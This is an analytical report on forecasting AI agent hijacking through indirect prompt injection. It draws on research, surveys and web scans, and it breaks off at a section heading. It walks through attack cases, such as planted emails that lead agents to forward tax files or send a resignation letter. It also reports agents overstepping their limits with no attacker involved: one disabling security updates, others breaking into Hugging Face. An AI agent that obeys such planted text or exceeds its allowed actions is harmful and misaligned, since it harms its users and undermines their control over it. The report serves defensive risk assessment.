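# Forecasting how many AI agents will be hijacked as people delegate more to them

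## What agent hijacking is, and what a forecast has to estimate

Agent hijacking is an attack in which an outsider makes an AI agent do something its user did not want. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act for someone, for example by sending email, running code or making purchases. Attackers mostly reach agents through what the agents read, because strangers can put instructions in emails, web pages and shared files. A forecast has to estimate how many hijackings will happen as people delegate more work to agents, and whether they will come as a steady stream of separate cases or as one event that hits many organisations at once.

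*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an agent as a model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and planning software, which together work without continuous human intervention. People delegate to an agent by handing over tasks along with the access those tasks need. Often the agent keeps standing access, which is permission that stays in force between tasks, such as a stored login or an open connection to a mailbox. Agents also do much of their work in unattended runs, during which no person approves their individual actions. Such runs are becoming normal. The software developer Simon Willison noted in 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now starts by default in a mode that does not stop for the user's approval at each step.

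### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and predicts the next token. The developer's rules, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened are all in that sequence. Developers tag each part with its source and train models to give the developer's and user's parts more authority than the rest. But the tags are also tokens, and the training makes a model less likely to follow instructions from other sources without ruling it out.

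In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by building the query so that the database engine treats anything typed into the form as data. A language model has no separate channel for data. Labels and warnings around outside text help, but they "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

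Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) support this. The study trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which source the model was treating a piece of text as coming from. The training passages were identical except for their tags, so the classifiers could not rely on writing style. In four open-weight models, text written like a user's request still registered as the user's, at 76 to 88%, when its tag marked it as a tool's output. This confusion also predicted the models' behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as the user's to 70% when it registered most strongly.

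In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted one another, such as rival naming styles for the same field. They varied whether the instructions appeared in the operator's policy, the user's message, a tool result or a saved note. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When an operator's policy came first and a later instruction contradicted it, every Qwen model usually followed the later instruction, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models, when they acted at all, mostly followed the policy. At most 3% of the replies flagged or hedged the conflict, so users would seldom learn of it from the output. The results show that an instruction's position can greatly affect whether a model follows it, but they don't measure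 how often hijackings succeed, because none of the instructions were attacks and the leading commercial agents run on other models.

### One message in a mailbox

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, to make the agent serve someone other than its user. The injection is called "indirect" because the attacker needs no access to the agent itself.

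OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in the company's web browser, gives an everyday example in which a user asks the agent to summarise their unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent opens the message as part of its task, and the instruction enters the same input sequence as the user's request. If the model treats the instruction as a request to follow, the agent finds the documents and sends them, using permissions the user granted for other purposes. The attacker does this without stealing a password or breaking any software, and the email reaches the mail server as if the user had sent it.

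That example is hypothetical, but a similar attack has worked in a test at OpenAI. The company trained a model to search for attacks on OpenAI's agent, and one attack it found used an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email during the task and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI used attacks like this one to retrain the agent's model.

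Criminals are trying the same channel. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. They contained a conventional lure for the human recipient and hidden text that could lead the recipient's AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Such emails are evidence of attempts, which count as hijackings only if an agent complies.

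Companies that sell agents do not expect to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote that it "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise wrote that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from. A forecaster can therefore assume that some share of the prompt injections agents encounter will keep succeeding, but the size of that share is an open question.

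### The lethal trifecta

Many agents read hostile text and do no damage, because they have nothing worth taking or no way to pass it on. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. The mailbox attack fails if any one of these is missing. An agent that reads only its owner's notes never sees the stranger's instruction, and one that cannot send anything cannot deliver the tax documents.

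A mailbox supplies all three, and so do some connectors, the add-ons that link an agent to an outside service. Willison describes one for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. Vendors promptly fixed most of the flaws of this type that researchers had reported in their products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They cannot do that for users who combine tools themselves, where one tool provides access to private data and another provides a way to send it out.

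The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it is too narrow for hijacking in general. The agent that sent the resignation letter, for example, leaked no secret. An agent that can pay invoices or delete files can also do harm without sending out private data. For those cases, the third ingredient is better read as the ability to take any consequential action. The trifecta is still a useful first filter for deciding which agents to count.

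### Misbehaving agents and AI-driven malware

Agents also do unwanted things with no outsider involved. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance discusses such behaviour separately from malicious exploitation, and gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also belong in this category. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the break-in involved no prompt injection into the attacking model. The distinction matters for counting because removing every hostile instruction from the internet would stop hijackings through content but not this kind of misbehaviour.

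Malware that runs on a language model differs from a hijacked agent because the attacker uses the model from the start, instead of turning a user's agent against them. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a program found by Cisco researchers that can direct its own activity on an infected machine without an operator. According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), it queries several language models to choose its next action, and nobody has confirmed its use against real victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported other AI-enabled malware in active operations. Headlines about "AI attacks" cover both such malware and hijacked agents, so a count based on headlines will mix the two.

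Jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a model to break its own rules, also does not count as hijacking. Willison points out that developers who confuse it with prompt injection tend to dismiss both as merely embarrassing for the model's vendor.

### Four factors

For hijackings that arrive through content, the expected number in any period is a product:

**expected hijackings = agents running × pieces of outside content each one reads × share of that content carrying a hostile instruction × chance that an encounter succeeds**

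Suppose, for illustration, that a million agents each read 200 pieces of outside content a day, one piece in a million is hostile, and one hostile encounter in a hundred succeeds. Together, the agents would encounter 200 hostile instructions a day, and two of those would lead to a hijacking. If the number of agents grows tenfold and each reads three times as much, hijackings rise to 60 a day, even though attackers have done nothing new and the models are as robust as before. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, similarly concludes that even moderate success rates add up to substantial risk as agents act on their own more often. Defenders can offset this growth only by cutting the success rate as fast as delegation rises.

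Each factor requires different evidence. Adoption surveys and vendors' user figures give a rough number of agents, but many surveys don't separate agents from chatbots. Usage logs show how much each agent reads, but most of them stay inside companies. Web scans and email filter records can indicate what share of content is hostile. That share probably depends on the number of agents, because attackers have more reason to write hostile text when more agents might read it.

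Evidence on the success rate comes from controlled tests, competitions and bug bounties (rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws), and it is easy to misread. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports about 34,000 runs in which researchers planted hostile text in test environments. The agent read the text in 53.4% of runs. It took the harmful action in 20.4% of those runs and 0.2% of the others, or about 11% of all runs. A forecaster who multiplied the number of hostile texts that agents read by 11% instead of 20.4% would understate hijackings by nearly half, because the 11% already accounts for texts that agents never read.

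NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. This shows that a determined attacker with many tries can hijack an agent, but not what happens when an average agent encounters average hostile text, most of which nobody has tuned against that agent. Definitions of hijacking also vary. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions government evaluations that counted a malicious action as soon as the agent attempted it, even if its tools then blocked it.

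A forecast based on averages will also be too low if the agents that read the most are the easiest to hijack. Suppose there are a million agents, and one in every million items they read contains a hostile instruction. Half the agents read 10 items a day and are hijacked by one in 1,000 of the hostile instructions they read, while the other half read 1,000 items a day and are hijacked by one in 50. Multiplying the averages gives 5.3 hijackings a day, but calculating each half separately and adding the results gives about 10.

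Incident records offer a check on the product of the four factors because they count hijackings directly, though only those that somebody noticed and reported. They also include hijackings that did not involve hostile content. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, treats hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, but an outsider can take control in other ways. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that another browser extension could trigger built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome as if the user had clicked, and so make it read the user's email. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, this happened silently. The four factors don't cover such cases, which need a separate estimate.

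### Access, spread and shared faults

Some hijackings can do far more harm than others, so a count alone is not enough to forecast harm. By David C's rule of thumb, an injection can do as much damage as an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions nobody has reviewed since it was installed. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent. A forecast of harm therefore needs to estimate exposure, which is the number of agents that outsiders could hijack, weighted by what each could do if hijacked. Exposure can rise even if the number of agents stays the same, because people connect them to more accounts.

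The product also treats cases as independent, but agents are linked. A hijacked agent with a mailbox can send hostile messages to other agents, which raises the share of hostile content they receive. How far hijacking spreads this way depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. Many agents may also rely on the same model, connector or cloud service, and a weakness in it can raise the chance of a successful attack on all of them on the same day.

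Links between hijackings can change the risk greatly without changing the expected number. If 1,000 hijackings are expected each year and they are independent, the yearly count will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100, and forecasters can estimate the rate from a few years of records. A 1% yearly chance of a single fault that leads to 100,000 hijackings also gives an expected 1,000 a year. But about 99 years in 100 would then have no hijackings, and forecasters could learn almost nothing about the danger from a decade without any.

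## How much work and access people hand to agents

The number of agents running is the first factor in the forecast, and it is hard to estimate. Surveys count people or organisations that use agents, or that use any AI, and one person can run several agents. Estimates of agent use in 2026 surveys range from 12% to more than 70%, depending on what the researchers count. Usage records show how long some agents work and how often users approve their actions. There is much less evidence about what agents can access.

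### Why survey results range so widely

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for the consulting firm McKinsey. They defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion a year, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22%, almost the same as a year earlier. Including organisations that were still experimenting with agents or running pilots raises the shares to 73% for the larger organisations and 59% for the smaller ones. No more than 12% of all respondents reported agents at scale in any single business function.

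The US Census Bureau's business survey has a far larger sample, about 1.2 million businesses, but it asks about AI in general. Only about 10% of the sample responded in the months that *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed. For most of 2026 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. It gave "virtual agents" as an example alongside machine learning and voice recognition, so a shop with a simple chatbot and a bank whose agents pay invoices would both answer yes. Between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). The share had reached 24.6% by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the bureau's data by the consultant Kent Applied. Businesses'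 own predictions in the spring had implied a lower share, about 22%, by autumn.

Small changes in wording can move these figures a lot. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159% (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note). In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again because of an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". The form explains the new name, which should limit confusion (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Just before the October change, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, up from about 30% in February.

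Results also depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. Allen compared three American surveys from late 2025 whose headline results ranged from 18% to 78%, and attributed most of the gap to this choice. Imagine nine firms with ten employees each that don't use AI, and one firm with 110 employees that does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 55% of employees work at a firm that uses it. If 30 people at the large firm use it themselves, only 15% of workers use AI. In the actual American economy, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but 56% of employment, and they adopt AI the most. In the Census data, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

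Survey results may also depend on who answers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use because others expect them to make their companies more efficient.

Surveys of software developers measure the use of agents specifically. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports a late-April poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals. In that poll, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey. Most of the increase was in daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), its annual survey later in the year, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Among respondents who used AI, 66% used coding agents, according to Stack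 Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). But respondents choose to take part, and the company finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. They may not represent developers worldwide, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What counts as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
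| McKinsey, from Tinkoff and colleagues | People at all levels, 97 countries | Organisation is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, from the U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Business used any AI in the last two weeks | 17–20% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, from Allen | US individuals | Person uses generative AI at work | 41% of workers |
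| Survey of Business Uncertainty, from Allen | US executives | Firm has adopted any AI, weighted by employment | 78% |
| April poll, from Stack Overflow | Developers and other professionals | Person uses agents at work, however rarely | 59% |
| Annual survey, from Stack Overflow | Developers who use AI | Person uses coding agents | 66% |

The trend within one survey is more useful for a forecast than the level. Over roughly a year, the share of American businesses using any AI grew by a factor of 1.4, the share of large organisations scaling agents by 1.5, and the share of developers using agents by 1.9. The last figure is the least certain because it compares a small poll with a much larger survey. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that the number of users grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, with slower growth at small organisations.

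### How long agents run, and who approves their actions

Usage records are more direct evidence than surveys of what people do with agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, and the rest came from the company's API, which other businesses use to build products on its models.

For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to these new users and to people returning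 from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Long unattended runs were rare, but at a rate of one in a thousand, a service that handles ten million turns a day would still have 10,000 of them.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

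That kind of supervision probably protects less well against hijacking than against ordinary mistakes. A user watching an agent can stop it when it spends ten minutes on the wrong problem, but a hijacked agent can send an email before the user reacts. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Checking the finished work may also miss a hijacking. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 48% of respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, but a hijacked coding agent could deliver working code and leak a password during the same task.

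The approval figures are probably already too low. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. That is no longer the default, so new users may start out delegating as much as earlier users did only after hundreds of sessions.

Developers seem more cautious in their own accounts. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems. These results are compatible with Anthropic's because Anthropic counted sessions rather than people, and a minority of heavy users can account for many sessions.

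Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) made through its API outside Claude Code. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so the true level is probably lower. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

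Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about mistakes, but it is weak evidence about hijacking because it measures what agents did for their users. An agent that has only drafted replies for a year can still send one for an attacker if it has permission.

A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic reports average use of 20 hours per user per week. It also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. That is faster than the growth in any of the surveys. Some of it could come from existing users using agents on more of their projects, which would not appear in a count of users.

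### What agents can reach

An agent with standing access to a mailbox, meaning it can open the mailbox at any hour, poses a greater risk than one that opens it once while the owner watches. The main surveys don't measure standing access. McKinsey asked how far organisations had deployed agents in each business function, and the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI. Neither question covers stored logins, connected mailboxes or code repositories. Anthropic's study of autonomy didn't measure standing access either, because it looked at tool calls, which record what an agent did at one moment but not which permissions it kept afterwards. The forecast therefore has to assume what share of agents have standing access.

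Claude Code's requests for access give indirect evidence of how much access people grant. When it stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing credentials, tokens or other access. Agents therefore sometimes start work without everything they need, and users then decide whether to provide it. If users grant access during a task and don't withdraw it afterwards, an agent's reach will grow with use, much as automatic approval does. Anthropic did not track whether users withdraw it.

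The API data also contain groups of actions that would make little sense without standing access. In one, agents monitored email and alerted operators to urgent business messages. In another, they checked the health of computer systems during automatic, regularly scheduled "heartbeat checks". Both groups scored high for autonomy (7.5 and 8.0 out of 10) and low for risk (1.7 and 1.1). The risk scores estimate the harm if the action itself goes wrong, which is usually small for a missed alert, and do not include the danger from outsiders. An agent that monitors a business mailbox reads strangers' messages and has access to private correspondence, so it meets two of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta. These groups are evidence that companies run such agents, but they do not show how many are in use.

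Developers appear to keep agents away from some of their most sensitive systems. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers rely on. This limits direct damage more than access, because a coding agent on a developer's own computer can often use logins stored there, including some for systems it was not meant to use.

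Self-hosted agents are especially hard to count. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their accounts. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 17% of respondents had used it and 32% wanted to. The 17% figure doesn't distinguish someone who tried it for an afternoon from someone who has left it running for months with access to their email. Download totals would have a similar problem, since they include repeat and abandoned installations. Internet scans miss agents behind a home router or company firewall. Published OpenClaw configurations can show which security settings some owners chose, but not how many agents are running. Model providers see the requests that self-hosted agents send them, but Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, let alone count the agents behind them.

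### From users to exposed agents

Perhaps 1.1 million to 4.4 million developers let an agent act without approval on a given day. This estimate assumes that 30 million people worldwide write code for a living, a round number chosen for the calculation. If the 37% daily use in the April poll held for all of them, about 11 million would use an agent every day. The respondents were probably keener on AI than most developers, so half that number, 5.5 million, is a sensible lower figure. If 20% to 40% of daily users let the agent act without approval, as in Claude Code sessions, the low estimate is 20% of 5.5 million and the high estimate is 40% of 11 million.

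This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. It treats a share of sessions as a share of people, and it applies the habits of one product's users to everyone. It also leaves out office assistants, customer service agents and everyone who is not a developer. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, so the omitted uses could be about as large. The estimate also counts users rather than agents, and some users run more than one. About 17% of respondents in the April poll used several specialised agents, and 16% used several that overlapped or worked together. Both groups were more likely to use agents daily than people with a single agent.

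Exposure can grow much faster than the number of users. Suppose one million people use agents and 20% of them have given their agent standing access, which exposes 200,000 agents. If the number of users doubles and the share with standing access rises to 40%, 800,000 agents are exposed. That is four times as many, though an adoption survey would show only that the number of users had doubled. If each exposed agent also connects to three accounts instead of two, the number of connected accounts rises sixfold, from 400,000 to 2.4 million.

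The percentages for standing access in this example are invented, but something similar has happened with approvals. Claude Code users roughly doubled their use of full automatic approval between their first sessions and their 750th, so unattended work can double without any new users. Daily use among Stack Overflow's respondents likewise grew by a factor of 2.6 while overall use grew by a factor of 1.9.

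Adoption surveys will become less informative as adoption nears 100%. The share of developers who use agents is 59%, so it can grow by a factor of at most 1.7. Once it levels off, a forecaster who relied on the survey would conclude that exposure had stopped growing, even if users were connecting more accounts, running more agents and leaving them working overnight.

### What could slow the growth

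Cost modestly limits the use of AI agents. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about 10% said they had limited its use of agents. But 60% expected to increase their investment in AI over the next year. Among Stack Overflow's respondents, the share who saw cost as a barrier to using agents fell from 53% to 38% in a year. The share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier also fell, from 56% to 44%.

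Delegation could grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance than in software because an agent's work may be harder to check. Developers can run code and see whether it works, but checking a legal, medical or financial answer may take almost as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic suggests that trust could develop more slowly in these fields. Still, its researchers concluded that current models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them, so delegation could keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving.

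Official advice could reduce exposure without reducing adoption. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published in April 2026, describes a purchasing agent with unreviewed permissions. If firms narrowed such permissions, the number of agents could keep rising while the harm from each hijacking fell. The guidance is advisory, so its effect depends on whether firms follow it.

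The surveys offer little evidence on that. Stack Overflow ran its poll in the month the guidance came out, so the 60% who blocked unapproved changes had probably formed the habit earlier. McKinsey's survey began in May, but its published results don't cover whether organisations had applied the guidance. In that survey, the organisations with the largest financial gains from AI, about 6% of the sample, were more likely than others to scale agents and to work on preventing unauthorised or unintended actions. If that pattern holds, some of the heaviest users may also be among the more careful, and exposure would grow more slowly than the number of agents. A direct test would be to ask firms how many of their agents hold stored logins, and when somebody last reviewed what those logins allow.

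## How often agents meet hostile instructions

An agent's encounter rate, or how often it reads a hostile instruction, depends on how much it reads and what share of that is hostile. On the public web, about eight pages in a million contain a detectable prompt injection, and most of those are pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away. Researchers know much less about the share in email, support tickets and code, where attackers can choose who receives their text.

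### A scan of 1.2 billion pages

The best evidence about the web comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) and gave 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, handling similar ones in groups, and kept only text that served as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

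Site operators had placed 81% of these injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that platforms publish for other people, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts, on 127 pages. To get text onto a popular site that someone else runs, an attacker has to use a listing, a comment or an advertisement, and few people seem to have used comments in late 2025.

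To study what the injections were for, the researchers added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found these by searching for the telltale phrases, so the additions help to describe injections but not to estimate how common they are. Of the combined 15,387 injections, each of which could have several purposes, 58% tried to disrupt the AI system, nearly always by making it produce nonsense. About 27% tried to stop AI companies from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, 20% tried to expose bots, for example in job applications, and about 10% promoted a product, website or job candidate. Only 157 tried to make an agent run a harmful command, and 13 tried to steal information.

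The instructions usually targeted crawlers and scrapers, which collect web pages in bulk, so a user's agent would mostly encounter them by accident. But the attempts at theft and harmful commands mainly targeted customer support agents. These agents may have access to customer data and internal systems, so even rare injections could do serious damage.

The injections were also repetitive. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of cases. The most common accounted for 23%. That should help defenders, who can filter out a few dozen patterns. But the search method probably exaggerates the repetition, because a search for known phrases finds texts that resemble one another.

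For the same reason, the count is a lower bound, and nobody knows how many injections the search missed. It could miss injections that use other languages, unfamiliar wording, disguised text or images, and pages that show hostile text only to AI agents. The undercount is probably worst for the most dangerous injections, since a careful attacker would avoid phrases that every filter looks for.

### What one agent would meet

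About 8 pages per million contained injections (9,676 of 1.2 billion). At that rate, an agent that reads 1,000 web pages a day, or 365,000 a year, would meet about three pages with injections each year. The table splits this figure by purpose, on the assumption that the mix of purposes in the combined data also holds for Common Crawl.

| Purpose of the injection | Pages per million | One agent reading 1,000 pages a day | A million such agents |
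|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 8 | 3 a year | 8,000 a day |
| Promoting a product, site or person | 0.9 | 1 every 3 years | 900 a day |
| Harmful commands or theft of information | 0.1 | 1 every 26 years | 100 a day |

Ordinary web pages therefore pose little danger to a single user, but a large population of agents would meet dangerous text every day. The last two rows add up to about one page in a million, the share assumed in the illustration of the four factors.

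Few agents would meet injections at the average rate, because the 9,676 affected pages were on only one in every 87,000 hosts, averaging 34 pages each. Most agents would never visit such a site, but an agent that worked through one could meet dozens of injections in an afternoon. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and one million, so an agent that mostly reads well-known sites would meet fewer than three injections a year. Job listing and shopping sites had higher rates, even among some popular domains, so agents that screen candidates or compare prices may meet more.

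Some agents would also never receive the injections on the pages they open. At least 45% of those in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, the technical data a server sends along with a page. Software that passes only the page's text to the model discards these headers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey such text. They took 100 different injections, each with the page it came from, and gave each page to 13 models in four formats to summarise, for a total of 5,200 trials. With plain text, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials. The rate was 1.1% with the page's HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2% with the server's full response. Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was invisible to human readers, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

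The rates for the longer formats are low partly because many pages were too long for the models, which produced no usable answer in 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the full-response trials. Converting pages to plain text may also have removed some injections. If so, the models followed more than 3.9% of the injections that reached them.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, complied most often, in 4.2% of trials across all formats and 8% of those with plain text. Large open models complied in 1.2% of trials. Medium-sized models complied in 0.6%, as did the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The closed models flagged the injection in 25% of trials and the small ones in 5%. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

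If an agent read 1,000 pages a day and obeyed 3.9% of the injections it encountered on the open web, it would obey one about every nine years, usually producing a spoiled summary. The trials measured how often existing web text changes a model's output. They did not involve agents with tools, so they could not measure how often that text causes a harmful action. Injections that attackers tune against a particular agent succeed far more often in tests.

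### Whether the web is getting more hostile

Google (2026) scanned several monthly releases of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, to measure change over time. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. Malicious cases, which included attempts to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google counted pranks, self-promotion and most efforts to deter AI agents separately.

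The malicious cases Google found were unsophisticated. Most came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Google saw no significant use of the stronger data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

A comparison of two dates cannot establish a trend, but a 32% rise every three months would triple the number of cases in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04). Google published the percentage without the number of cases. If the number was small, the rise could easily be chance, as with a rise from 25 cases to 33. Chance could not explain a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 if the cases were independent, but often they are not, because one operator can put the same text on every page of a site. One of the most common templates in Khodayari and colleagues' data appeared on 548 pages of a single host.

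Older copies of the affected pages suggest slower growth. Khodayari and colleagues looked up their 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive and found that at least 5,672 already contained an injection a year earlier. The number of such pages therefore grew by a factor of at most 1.7 in the year to October 2025, and by less if other pages lost their injections during that year. This limit covers injections of all kinds, and malicious ones could have grown faster. It is reasonable to assume for now that malicious text on the web grows by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, but there is little evidence for it.

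### Why Check Point's figures are so different

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* shows a much steeper rise. In the security company's data, detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. Check Point's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, describes this simply as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections.

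The full report defines the rate more narrowly, as a monthly median detection rate given separately for short and long payloads. The rate for short payloads stayed roughly stable, while the rate for long ones approached 1% of observed prompts in May. A prompt here is the input to a model, which for an agent can include web pages, documents and the output of other tools. Check Point Research inferred that the long payloads were indirect injections because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive through content, but it did not establish this.

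The detection rate can rise even if attackers change nothing. Suppose the detector flags 2% of long prompts and no short ones, and long prompts grow from 10% to 50% of all prompts because more customers run agents. Detections then rise fivefold, from 0.2% to 1% of prompts, even though the content is no more hostile than before. This may have happened, since the company notes that prompts grew to include large blocks of outside content as agents became more common. Such a rise would still mean more encounters with hostile instructions, but only because agents were reading more. A forecaster who also multiplied by growth in the number of agents and in how much they read would count the same change twice.

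Google's 32% and Check Point's fivefold rise can both be correct because they cover different months, and Google counted pages in an archive while Check Point counted prompts sent to working AI systems. The attacks also differ in their goals. The most common goal in the attacks Check Point Research reviewed from late 2025 was to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Only nine of Khodayari and colleagues' 15,387 web injections tried to do that. People who type attacks directly into a chatbot probably account for much of this difference.

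The attack rates are even further apart than their growth rates. A rate of 1% is 10,000 prompts per million, more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. An agent that processed 1,000 prompts a day would meet ten attacks a day at the 1% rate, compared with three a year at the web-page rate. False alarms could explain part of the gap. More than half of Khodayari and colleagues' phrase matches in Common Crawl were harmless, and a detector that wrongly flagged one prompt in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms per million prompts. The 1% is best treated as a high estimate of how often business AI systems receive attacks of any kind, not as the rate at which agents meet indirect injections.

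### Fraud attempts on live websites

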